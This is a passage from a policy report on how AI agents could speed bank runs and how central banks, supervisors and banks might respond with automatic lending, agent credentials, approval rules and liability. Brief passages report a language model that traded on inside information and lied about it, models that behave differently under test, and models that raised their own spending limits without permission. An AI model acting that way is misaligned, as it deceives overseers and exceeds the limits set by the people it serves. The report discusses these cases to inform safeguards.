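Officials could speed up their own response instead of slowing down depositors' agents. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that an AI deciding whether to run will take into account the central bank's likely response. If it predicts that the response will be too slow, it may run when it would otherwise have stayed. Requiring a person to approve each rescue could therefore make a crisis more likely as well as harder to stop.

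Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to develop their own AI, link it directly to the systems of the firms they supervise, and set up emergency lending that starts automatically under preset rules. They also want supervisors to track which AI systems banks use, especially for managing cash.

### Official AI and links to private systems

An authority can run an openly available model on its own computers, which gives it more control but probably a weaker system. It can also buy a better system from a company, at some risk to confidential data. In an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Danielsson and Uthemann estimate that a good private system would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. They suggest hiring a supplier in the authority's own country.

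The Bank of Korea runs its own platform on a Korean model. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects most other authorities to use the same few models as private firms. Official and private systems might then make the same mistakes. If a model wrongly concludes from a news report that a bank is failing, a supervisor who checks with the same model may get the same answer. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) list uniform models and excessive trust among the features of AI that may add to systemic risk.

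Authorities often cannot legally share data with each other. With federated learning, each one trains a model on its own data and shares only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Computer scientists have recovered training examples from finished models and from shared updates, so Danielsson and Uthemann are too confident when they write that there is practically no way to work back from the weights to the data. Sharing weights would still reveal much less than sharing the records.

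A direct link would let a supervisor's system query a bank's AI about how it would react to an event. Suppose supervisors query the cash-management systems of ten banks and find that two would stop lending to other banks if bond prices fell by 5%, but nine would if prices fell by 8%. The supervisors would then know, before the market reached it, that there is a tipping point between 5% and 8%.

Danielsson and Uthemann call such links technically straightforward, but getting reliable answers would be harder. They cite an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and then lied about it. Breeden also mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. The links would also miss many of the agents that matter in a bank run, because supervisors oversee banks, not the software that start-ups and households use.

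### A loan triggered by rule

Danielsson and Uthemann propose two kinds of automatic facility. In the simpler kind, software lends when a measure crosses a preset threshold. In the "strategic" kind, an official AI watches for weaknesses, uses the links to simulate possible rescues and carries out the best one, either by itself or with a human on the loop. They think central banks will probably need both.

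The simpler kind does not need AI at all. Danielsson and Uthemann leave most of its details open, but at the invented bank, with $10 million in cash, $90 million in good loans, $40 million of insured deposits and $52 million of uninsured ones, it could work like this:

1. **Data.** Banks' risk managers track possible outflows, the bank's ability to raise funding and its ability to turn assets into cash, according to *Rethinking bank liquidity* (2026). A central bank can measure some outflows itself, because banks settle large payments through accounts they hold with it. Its software reads the bank's balance and its queue of outgoing payments every second.
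2. **Trigger.** The software lends if, for three minutes in a row, the bank's cash would run out within half an hour at the current pace. It lends at once if the queued payments exceed the cash. When depositors start withdrawing $2 million a minute, the bank has $4 million left after three minutes, and the software acts.
3. **Collateral check.** The bank has already pledged all its loans, which support $63 million of borrowing after a 30% haircut. The software confirms that the valuation is recent and that no other lender has a claim on the loans.
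4. **Loan.** The central bank credits the bank with $10 million, at an interest rate somewhat above the market's. It lends another instalment whenever the bank's cash falls to $4 million, which happens every five minutes at this pace.
5. **Cap.** Lending stops at $42 million. Together with the bank's own cash, that is enough to pay every uninsured depositor. The bank reaches the cap after 23 minutes.
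6. **Human review.** The first instalment alerts staff at the central bank and the supervisor. The loan falls due at the end of the next working day, and before then they must decide whether to renew it, demand new capital or close the bank.

Central banks already automate some lending, but on a slower schedule. In the euro area, a bank's overdrawn central bank account at the end of the day automatically triggers a request for an overnight loan, which the bank gets if it has pledged enough collateral. Using such a loan during a run would be new, as would the speed and hours of lending.

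The collateral check is fast only if the bank has prepared its collateral beforehand. The European Union's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, asks banks to estimate the "time-to-mobilize" of each type of asset, according to Regnology's *SRB updates and consolidates the liquidity framework for crisis readiness*. The Board's framework assumes that a bank in crisis will already have pledged its best assets elsewhere. An asset that takes two days to mobilise should not count towards what a bank can borrow from a facility that has to lend within seconds.

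### What people still decide

People would still make the main decisions about this loan, but mostly before the run. The most important may be the size of the cap. Suppose again that uninsured depositors run if the bank can pay out less than 80% of their money, and that nobody will buy its loans within minutes. With a cap of $20 million, the bank can pay out $30 million of the $52 million, or 58%, so they run. A cap of $32 million raises the share to 81%, just enough to prevent the run. A low cap gives agents a reason to rush to withdraw before the money runs out, even though it may look prudent.

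Supervisors also have to decide which banks qualify. The software can detect that money is leaving but not whether the bank is solvent, and lending to an insolvent bank lets uninsured depositors escape losses at the insurer's expense. Supervisors could review every bank each quarter and remove the weakest from the list. Publishing the list could start a run on a bank that is removed, but keeping it secret would leave depositors unsure whether their bank has the facility, and the promise would lose much of its value. Supervisors could avoid both problems by closing or recapitalising a bank as soon as it stops qualifying, but they have often been slow to do so.

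The rule could include an override that lets two named officials stop lending for a few listed reasons, such as a data fault, fraud or a court order. They would have five minutes between instalments, which is enough time to stop the next one but not to value a bank. A broader power to stop "if circumstances require" would bring back the doubt that the facility is meant to remove. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that people cannot effectively supervise AI working at machine speed. The same is true of simple software, so the cap has to limit the damage even if nobody intervenes.

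### False alarms, attacks and adaptation

A trigger sensitive enough to catch every run will also produce many false alarms. Even the strict test that Cipriani and colleagues used to find runs in payment records would have flagged up to 0.2% of ordinary days. At that rate, the test would produce up to about 330 false alarms a year across 663 banks, assuming 250 business days.

If a false alarm triggered an automatic loan, the bank would pay about $1,400 in interest to borrow $10 million for a day at 5% a year, and it could repay the loan the next morning. Closing a bank by mistake would do far more harm, which is a good reason to automate lending before closures. The larger risk of automatic lending is that depositors' agents learn of the loan and treat it as a sign of trouble. The central bank could reduce this risk by publishing only total lending, after a delay.

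The trigger could also require withdrawals by at least 20 customers, so that one large payment would not set it off. That would prevent many false alarms but might miss a run by a few very large depositors, such as the one at Signature Bank.

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest using market indicators as triggers, but these look less suitable than payments for detecting a deposit run. In March 2023, a trigger based on a 20% fall in share prices would have missed 13 of the 22 banks that had runs and caused lending to 21 others that did not need it.

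Market prices and news are also easier to manipulate than payment records. Someone who had bet against a bank's shares could spread a false report, trigger the automatic loan and then publicise the loan as proof that the report was true. They would have to move real money to imitate a run in payment records. If the trigger were a trained AI instead of a simple rule, attackers could try to corrupt its training data or design inputs that it misreads. Daníelsson warns that no comprehensive defence against such attacks exists yet.

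An attacker could avoid the trigger by keeping withdrawals just below the threshold. In the example, a steady drain would have to take no more than a thirtieth of the bank's remaining cash each minute. Reducing the cash from $10 million to $1 million would then take more than an hour, which gives officials much longer than five minutes.

Honest banks and depositors will adapt too. A bank that can count on the central bank's loan has less reason to keep cash. If the invented bank lent out $8 million of its cash, it would earn about $440,000 more a year, a large gain for a bank with an annual profit of $1.1 million. The central bank would therefore need to require banks to hold a minimum amount of cash, as well as charge for the loan.

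Systems that learn from the past are more vulnerable to banks changing their behavior, because a pattern found under the old rules may disappear once banks know that officials rely on it. Gilson (2026) reports that researchers built a highly accurate model for detecting risky investments and forecasting financial vulnerabilities. But Gilson warns of moral hazard and suggests that regulators combine such predictions with economic theory about how firms will respond.

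Data errors could trigger a loan or block one. A feed might count the same payments twice, or a bank might leave repaid loans on its collateral list. The facility in the example has some protection against the collateral error. Since $60 million of loans is enough to support the full $42 million, the central bank would keep its normal safety margin even if a third of the listed loans did not exist. Double-counted payments are harder to deal with. Requiring the central bank's and the commercial bank's records to agree would prevent some mistaken loans, but a bank with poor records, like Signature, might then get nothing during a real run. It would be safer to lend one instalment when the records disagree and alert staff at once.

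### Legal power and responsibility

Whether a central bank can hand this decision to software depends on the kind of loan. Its board can usually set the terms of routine secured lending in advance, as the euro area does for its overnight loans. American law also allows secured loans to banks, but under the Federal Reserve's current rules a Reserve Bank has no obligation to make one. The Fed would have to commit itself to lending before depositors could rely on these loans.

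Emergency powers are harder to automate. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that large non-bank firms may also need access to automatic lending. In the United States, emergency lending to such firms generally requires a vote by the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary's approval. Congress would have to change the law before software could replace the vote or the approval.

Those votes may be worth keeping. A loan against sound collateral mainly changes when depositors get their money, whereas a guarantee of all deposits can impose losses on other banks or the public. Elected governments have a stronger claim than a central bank's software to decide who bears those losses.

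In *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (World Commerce Review), Danielsson and Uthemann propose six questions for judging official uses of AI. Judged by these questions, a simple loan is better than an AI that chooses what rescue to provide.

| Question | Loan triggered by rule | AI that chooses a rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Is there enough data? | Yes, for measuring payments | No, since serious crises are rare and differ from each other |
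| Do the rules stay the same? | Yes, during the loan | No, officials often change them in a crisis |
| Is the objective clear? | Yes: keep payments going, up to the cap | No, because governments decide whom to protect |
| Can the authority decide alone? | Often, for routine secured loans | Often not |
| Is it clear who is responsible? | Mostly the people who approved the rule | Hard to say |
| Could a mistake be catastrophic? | The cap and collateral limit the loss | Yes, if the AI has wide powers |

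Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argued that rare, unusual crises and unclear, changing objectives make machine learning difficult. Their 2025 policy brief adds that AI is least reliable for the most important decisions. This weakens their case for the strategic facility, which would rely on AI's judgement for such decisions. A human on the loop would help only if that person had time to understand the AI's choice.

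Responsibility for the simple loan is easier to trace, but investigators would still have to establish it. If the bank turned out to have faked its collateral, the loss could be the fault of the bank, the supervisors who kept it on the list, the staff who built the check or the board that approved the rule. A record of the data, the threshold and each instalment would help investigators decide. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that the audit trail of a complex AI may be too limited for that.

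### A predictable rule or deliberate ambiguity

Central banks have often avoided saying exactly whom they would rescue. This policy, called constructive ambiguity, is meant to make banks behave as if no help will come. It also lets officials take account of facts that nobody could foresee when writing a rule.

Uncertainty about whether a bank will be rescued does little to calm depositors, since a possible rescue lowers the cutoff for a run much less than a firm promise does. It may also fail to prevent depositors from all acting alike. People who are unsure about a rescue make different guesses, but AI agents built on the same model may all make the same pessimistic guess.

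Danielsson and Uthemann's 2024 paper supports automated facilities partly because a known rule can discourage coordinated runs. If traders know that a central bank will buy a bond once its price falls to 90, they have little reason to join a wave of selling that pays off only below 90. In a deposit run, publishing the rule for an automatic loan to the bank should be safer than publishing the rule for a gate on withdrawals. Agents try to withdraw before a gate closes, but a loan helps the bank pay them, so they have no reason to withdraw before it arrives unless the cap on the loan is too low.

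The two approaches can cover different stages of a rescue. The central bank could publish the eligibility conditions, haircuts and cap for the first day's loan, but promise nothing about what happens when that loan falls due. Depositors would know that their bank could pay them, but its owners and managers could not count on keeping it. Keeping the exact trigger secret might make manipulation slightly harder, though officials would then have to convince depositors that they would not quietly change it.

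### What exists in late 2026

The systems already in use mostly collect information. In April 2023, the Bank of Korea's governor said a run like Silicon Valley Bank's could be 100 times faster in South Korea. When this caused worry, the central bank pointed to its established real-time monitoring, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Bank of Korea "Credit Risk Up Due to SVB Incident"*. The central bank also planned to have a system by about 2028 in which banks would settle fast customer transfers with each other in real time.

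Elsewhere, many supervisors get their figures much less often. The European Central Bank moved from monthly to weekly liquidity data in September 2023, according to The News International's *ECB to monitor banks liquidity data to avert financial crisis risks*. A survey by the trade journal Central Banking found that around half of authorities had extensively or fully automated their collection of supervisory data, but automated systems can still collect data monthly rather than in real time.

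Britain and Canada are still working on changes. In February, the Bank of England published a discussion paper, *Future banking data* (2026). According to a summary by Wiles, filling known gaps may require more frequent reports, and a plan for the reforms will follow. In May, Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, published draft guidance on tools for monitoring liquidity during the day, *Intraday Liquidity Monitoring Tools* (2026).

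Detailed records are of little use in a run unless someone can analyse them in time. The FDIC studied the 2023 runs with data on individual depositors and wire transfers, but released the results three years after the banks failed (PCBB, 2026).

The Federal Reserve was using AI mostly for office work when Barr (2025) described its uses in *AI and Central Banking*. Staff used generative AI to write, code, do research and translate old computer code. The Fed was still exploring how AI could help with supervision, financial stability and payments.

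The best-known official experiment with financial AI agents is Project Logos, a research project that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) launched in June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are language models. Researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike. BIS also plans to study behaviour under stress, test interventions, and produce a working prototype and a report.

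The project could show whether an announcement calms AI investors or makes them all sell. But it simulates portfolio managers rather than depositors, so it will not show how quickly a bank would run out of cash unless researchers add withdrawals and a payment system.

*From prompts to payments* describes another experiment, in which an AI agent completed simulated cash-management tasks on a bank's side of the payment system and passed unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to people. This division of work might also suit a central bank, but it would fail in a fast run if the agent classed every withdrawal as unusual and passed it to people.

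Breeden's proposals go further but are at an earlier stage. One is a "digital twin" of the financial system, a model that central banks could use to simulate how firms affect each other. Another is "enhanced recovery options", which might include systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Breeden's example is Ukraine's Power Banking, a joint network launched in 2022 to keep banking services running during blackouts.

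Breeden was thinking mainly of cyberattacks, but an outage could also start a run if agents mistook it for a bank failure. Suppose an attack shuts down a sound bank on a Saturday. Another bank with a recent copy of the customers' balances could let them pay for food and fuel while engineers restored the system. The second bank would be paying with its own money, so the banks would have to agree beforehand on limits, who covers errors and what happens if the first bank turns out to be insolvent. The arrangement could prevent a panic caused by lost access, but it would not supply the cash for companies to withdraw all their uninsured deposits.

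Such an arrangement was still an idea in late 2026, but the Bank of England had started planning related tests. It will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of firms' ability to withstand cyberattacks and disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate their responses to several cyber incidents at once. Neither will test a run on deposits by AI agents.

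## Rules for agents that move money

Insurance, pauses and emergency loans don't require any changes to depositors' agents. Banks and regulators could also set rules for the agents themselves, so that fewer can send a large sum as soon as a warning appears.

Barr said in November 2026 that when agents tried to act in retail accounts, major banks could not verify that the agent was genuine, that the customer had consented or that the action matched the customer's instructions. Charles quotes the four safeguards Barr proposed in response: strict authentication, explicit consent for specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that an official in another country raised similar concerns on the same day about accountability for agents and their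 authority to move money.

### What a bank can check before money moves

An agent that logs in with its owner's password looks to the bank like its owner. Banks designed their fraud and identity controls for people, as two industry leaders told an American Banker conference in June. It is safer for the bank to issue the agent its own credential at the owner's request. The bank then knows which agent is connecting and whom it represents, and can cancel the credential without locking the owner out.

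The bank still has to know what the owner agreed to. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. One remedy is a permission that the owner signs digitally and the bank's software can read. Suppose a company lets its agent pay listed suppliers up to $20,000 each and $100,000 a day in total, until the end of March. If the agent then orders a $400,000 transfer to a new bank, the software checks the order against the permission and rejects the transfer. The software can't check an order against an instruction as vague as "minimise my risk of loss".

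Britain already has something close to this. Since 2022, its largest banks have had to let customers authorise other firms to move money between the customer's own accounts, within limits on each payment and on the total over a period. That system predates today's agents. *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification* (Liang, 2026) reports that the banks' trade body still wants clearer rules on digital verification, as agents raise new questions about delegation and liability.

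The bank has to enforce the limits, because an agent may be able to change any limit it can access. Charles reports that nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on cryptocurrency wallets from Circle, the company behind USDC, without human permission. The limit also has to apply to the whole account. Otherwise, an owner with five agents, each allowed to move $100,000 a day, could move $500,000 a day.

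Banks can also hold an unusual transfer while they investigate it. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to do so for up to four business days, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A treasurer who moves money for fear that the bank will fail is not committing fraud, so the one-day delay on large transfers discussed earlier would need its own rule.

Most of these checks stop transfers that the owner does not want, but in a run the owners want their money out. An agent with a valid credential and a signed permission to move the whole balance would pass every check, and so would a thousand others in the same minute. Barr's values-based constraints are unlikely to fill this gap. Even if developers trained agents to consider the harm that a run does to other people, customers would soon abandon an agent that left their payroll in a failing bank for the sake of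 the other depositors.

### Asking the owner to approve each transfer

Bank of America wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Keeping a human in the loop this way slows a bank run.

The invented bank again has $10 million in cash and a run threshold of $42 million. Its $52 million of uninsured deposits belong to 52 companies with $1 million each, and bad news about the bank appears at 10 a.m. In the second and third rows of the table, every agent alerts its owner immediately, and every 30 minutes half of the owners who have not yet responded do so.

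| How the companies act | Orders exceed the bank's cash after | Orders reach the run threshold after |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act on standing permissions | Less than a minute | Less than a minute |
| Agents ask first, and every owner approves | 9 minutes | 71 minutes |
| Agents ask first, and a quarter of owners refuse | 13 minutes | Never |
| No agents; treasurers come across the news at random over eight hours | 1 hour 32 minutes | 6 hours 28 minutes |

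Requiring owners to approve their agents' transfers slows a run from less than a minute to more than an hour. That is long enough for an automatic loan or a prepared announcement, but officials needed eight hours in the first example of this kind. Even with this rule, the run is more than five times as fast as the one without agents, because the alert reaches every owner at the same moment.

The third row shows the other way approval could help. If 11 of the 52 owners refuse, orders stop at $41 million and the bank stays solvent. But owners may have good reason to approve. Suppose an owner has an account ready at another bank, so that approving a needless transfer costs only $10,000, while refusing a necessary one costs $200,000. The owner should approve if the chance that the bank fails is more than about 5%. An owner who has just received an alert, and guesses that the other companies have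 too, will easily put the chance higher than that.

Owners are more likely to refuse a transfer when the alert is plainly wrong. If an agent has confused the bank with another of a similar name, some owners will notice the mistake, and an approval step lets them stop the transfer. The approval screen could also show how much of the balance is insured and any statement from the bank's supervisor. These details might reassure the owner of a $200,000 account, but they would do less for a company with $1 million at a bank whose losses are real.

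An agent that asks its owner for approval at 3 a.m. may get no answer until breakfast, which gives officials several hours to intervene if somebody wakes them. A large share of owners may then approve between seven and eight o'clock, so the run moves quickly once it starts.

This delay disappears if owners can approve transfers in advance, and many will want to. If 20 of the 52 companies give their agents standing permission, those agents will order transfers of $20 million, twice the bank's cash, before anyone else has read the alert. Owners who insist on approving each transfer will be at the back of the queue, so they have good reason to stop insisting. The rule wouldn't have much effect unless it bound every large depositor and the bank enforced it.

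Under European payment rules, a customer's approval of an online payment is in many cases valid only for one amount and one payee. But customers may also put a payee on a trusted list, and the bank can then skip the check. A company's own account at a second bank is the kind of payee it would put on that list. Without an exception like this, though, people would have to approve hundreds of routine payments and would soon stop reading what they approve.

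Officials and firms disagreed in 2026 about how much to rely on people to oversee agents. Bank of America most firmly favours human approval, while the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden thought it unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for everything that agents do. People who supervise from on the loop, without approving each action, can miss problems as they develop. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an agent pursuing its assigned goal in an unexpected way can create weaknesses that are hard to spot in real time, and that the problems can grow as it keeps acting.

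The two positions are easier to reconcile for deposits than for agents in general. A company rarely transfers its entire balance, so asking a person to approve those transfers would be a small burden. Approval is a good defence against theft and error, but in a run it would delay withdrawals by only perhaps an hour.

### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

A regulator could test each agent before allowing it to move money. Suppose the agents of the 52 companies differ in how cautious they are. The most nervous one withdraws on the bad news alone. The second withdraws once one company has left, the third once two have, and so on up to the calmest, which waits until 51 have gone. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain riots.)

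Agents that look safe when tested separately can still cause a run together. A regulator shows each of 52 agents the bad news and a bank from which nobody has yet withdrawn, and 51 keep their company's money there. When all 52 face the same news at the same bank, the first withdrawal prompts a second, the second prompts a third, and so on until every company has withdrawn.

If the second agent waits for two withdrawals instead of one, the run ends after the first company withdraws its money, even though the agents' average caution barely changes. A test of the whole group can therefore also be falsely reassuring if the real mix of agents differs slightly from the one tested. Regulators would need to repeat the test with many different mixes and report how often the bank fails.

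Every agent in this example may be working correctly and serving its owner sensibly, given what the others do. Shared faults add to the danger. According to EconoTimes, Barr warned that a flaw common to several trading systems, or manipulated inputs, could disrupt markets more widely. The Bank of England distinguishes between the difficulty of controlling individual agents and the difficulty of controlling what happens when several interact.

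Limiting dependence on any one model would help most against shared faults. If agents built on one model manage $44 million of the invented bank's uninsured deposits, one misreading can push the bank past its threshold. If three models manage a third each, the same mistake by one of them moves about $17 million. That is more than the bank's cash but well short of the threshold, so the bank survives if it can borrow or sell loans and the other agents do not follow.

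Such a limit would be hard to apply. A model with a tenth of the national market might handle most of the deposits at a bank that serves start-ups, and a national limit would miss this. A limit for each bank would mean turning customers away because they had chosen a popular agent. Counting models also overstates diversity, since different companies' models tend to make similar decisions. They may also be given the same goals, and Barr warned that agents directed to maximise profit may converge on the same strategies, according to regreport.info's *Fed top supervisor urges approach of ‘agility, flexibility’ by regulators* (2025).

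Stress tests seem a more practical way to use the same information. A supervisor could treat all the deposits that one agent product manages as a single customer's and test whether the bank could repay them within an hour. If the largest product at the invented bank manages $30 million, the bank would fail with its cash alone but pass if it had already pledged its loans to the central bank. This approach leaves customers free to choose their agents and makes the bank prepare for one product withdrawing all the deposits it manages at once.

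The supervisor would need to know which agent manages which deposits. A credential that named the product and its underlying model would supply this information, which may be the best reason to require one. The supervisor would still miss agents that use borrowed passwords, or a model that a company runs under its own name.

Existing rules for banks do not cover these agents either. US guidance on model risk sets out how banks should test and monitor the models they use themselves, so it does not apply to an agent that a start-up rents from a software company. Officials have also focused mostly on the banks' side. In May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, addressed a government roundtable on AI's role in cybersecurity and risk management (Bowman, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*).

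### Whether an agent is a deposit broker

American law already has a category, deposit brokers, for businesses that place other people's money in banks. Regulators have long worried that these brokers move money from bank to bank in search of higher interest, which makes it hard for banks to plan. An agent that compares rates, opens an account and moves its owner's savings does much the same job.

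It is unclear whether a company that supplies AI agents would count as a deposit broker. Under a 2020 FDIC rule, a business can count as one if it has the authority to move customers' money to another insured bank. A company whose agents hold that authority for thousands of customers might qualify, but it could argue that it only supplies software and that each customer is moving their own money.

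Even if the "brokered" label applied, it would do little to stop a run. The law restricts the banks that accept brokered deposits, rather than the brokers or their customers, and it exempts well-capitalised banks. Signature and First Republic both met that standard on paper before they failed. The law also depends on banks knowing which of their deposits are brokered. A customer can open an account in person and give an agent control of it a year later, and the bank may never find out.

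The analogy with brokered deposits is more useful as a reason to collect information. Banks already report their brokered deposits. If they also had to report deposits controlled by agents, supervisors could see which banks rely most on those deposits. Regulating the companies that supply the agents directly would probably require new legislation.

### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Banks have been deciding for themselves who is responsible for what a customer's AI agent does. 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, reports that Citi changed its online terms in November 2026 so that anything a customer's outside agent does counts as the customer's own act, even if somebody hacks the agent. PNC and Citizens also changed their terms, and Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. In *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Collins (2026)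 says the message to customers is that they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake.

Courts may treat an agent's mistakes differently from hacking. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits what American consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report the problem quickly. It generally treats a transfer as authorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it. A transfer made by an agent that misreads the news could therefore count as authorised. The rule fits less well when a thief takes over the agent, because the customer never gave the thief access. Banks cannot remove the Act's protections by contract. Companies have weaker rights, since the Act covers only consumers.

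Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect these questions to reach the courts. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to customers. Bank of America is keeping its restrictions until it has worked out who is liable, and wants to avoid cases where customers cannot trace money that an agent has moved.

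Who bears the losses from an agent's mistakes will affect runs as well as refunds. An owner who bears them all has a reason to set tight limits on the agent, which slows a run a little. Making the companies that build agents liable could speed runs up. If customers can sue the maker when an agent leaves uninsured money in a bank that fails, a careful maker would design its agents to leave early. With the figures above, an agent that stays too long costs its owner $200,000, while one that leaves needlessly costs $10,000, which the owner may not even notice.

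Neither rule covers the harm to everyone else. If needless withdrawals bring down a sound bank, its shareholders and remaining depositors lose money, but no agent has broken its instructions and no single withdrawal caused the failure. Courts would struggle to divide the blame among thousands of owners. A compulsory delay would deal with part of this problem in advance, because nobody could fairly sue an agent's maker for obeying it.

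### What restrictions cost customers

The simplest rule, which several large banks have chosen, is to bar outside agents from moving any money. This protects customers from software they may not understand, and it slows a run. It also protects the banks' profits. Albu reports that the lenders that restricted agents were telling regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. For a saver earning 0.1%, that is the main reason to have an agent.

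Banks can be right about the danger and still have a conflict of interest. One test is whether a bank applies the same limits to its own agents. If it lets its own agent move a customer's cash between its products but bars an equally secure outside agent from moving that cash to a rival, the rule mainly keeps deposits at the bank. Regulators could require banks to publish their security conditions and accept any agent that meets them.

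Banks have started work on common standards. According to *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026), Bank of America, Capital One and others published principles in September for shopping and payments by agents, but financial technology and payment companies were already going ahead. Standards written by the largest banks could shut out small competitors, for example by requiring audits that only a big AI company can afford.

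American customers do not have a clear right to use an agent. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers access to their own account data, and its definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for an individual. Congress wrote that definition before AI agents existed, and it is unclear whether it covers software. Even if it does, the right covers access to information, not payments. Citi's policy makes a similar distinction, letting some approved services read balances but not send payments.

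A complete ban also creates safety risks. Some customers will hand over their passwords anyway, and their agents will pose as people to avoid being blocked. The bank then cannot count these agents, cap their transfers or cancel their access. People who find banking websites hard to use, for instance because of poor eyesight, would also lose a tool that could let them manage their own money.

The current restrictions fall on the wrong customers if the aim is to prevent runs. They mostly affect households, whose deposits are nearly all insured, and do not restrict large companies' treasury software. Rules designed to prevent runs would let an insured saver's agent move money to any bank once it had a credential and clear permission and had passed the usual fraud checks. They would require a delay and a person's approval before a company's agent could move millions of uninsured dollars at once.
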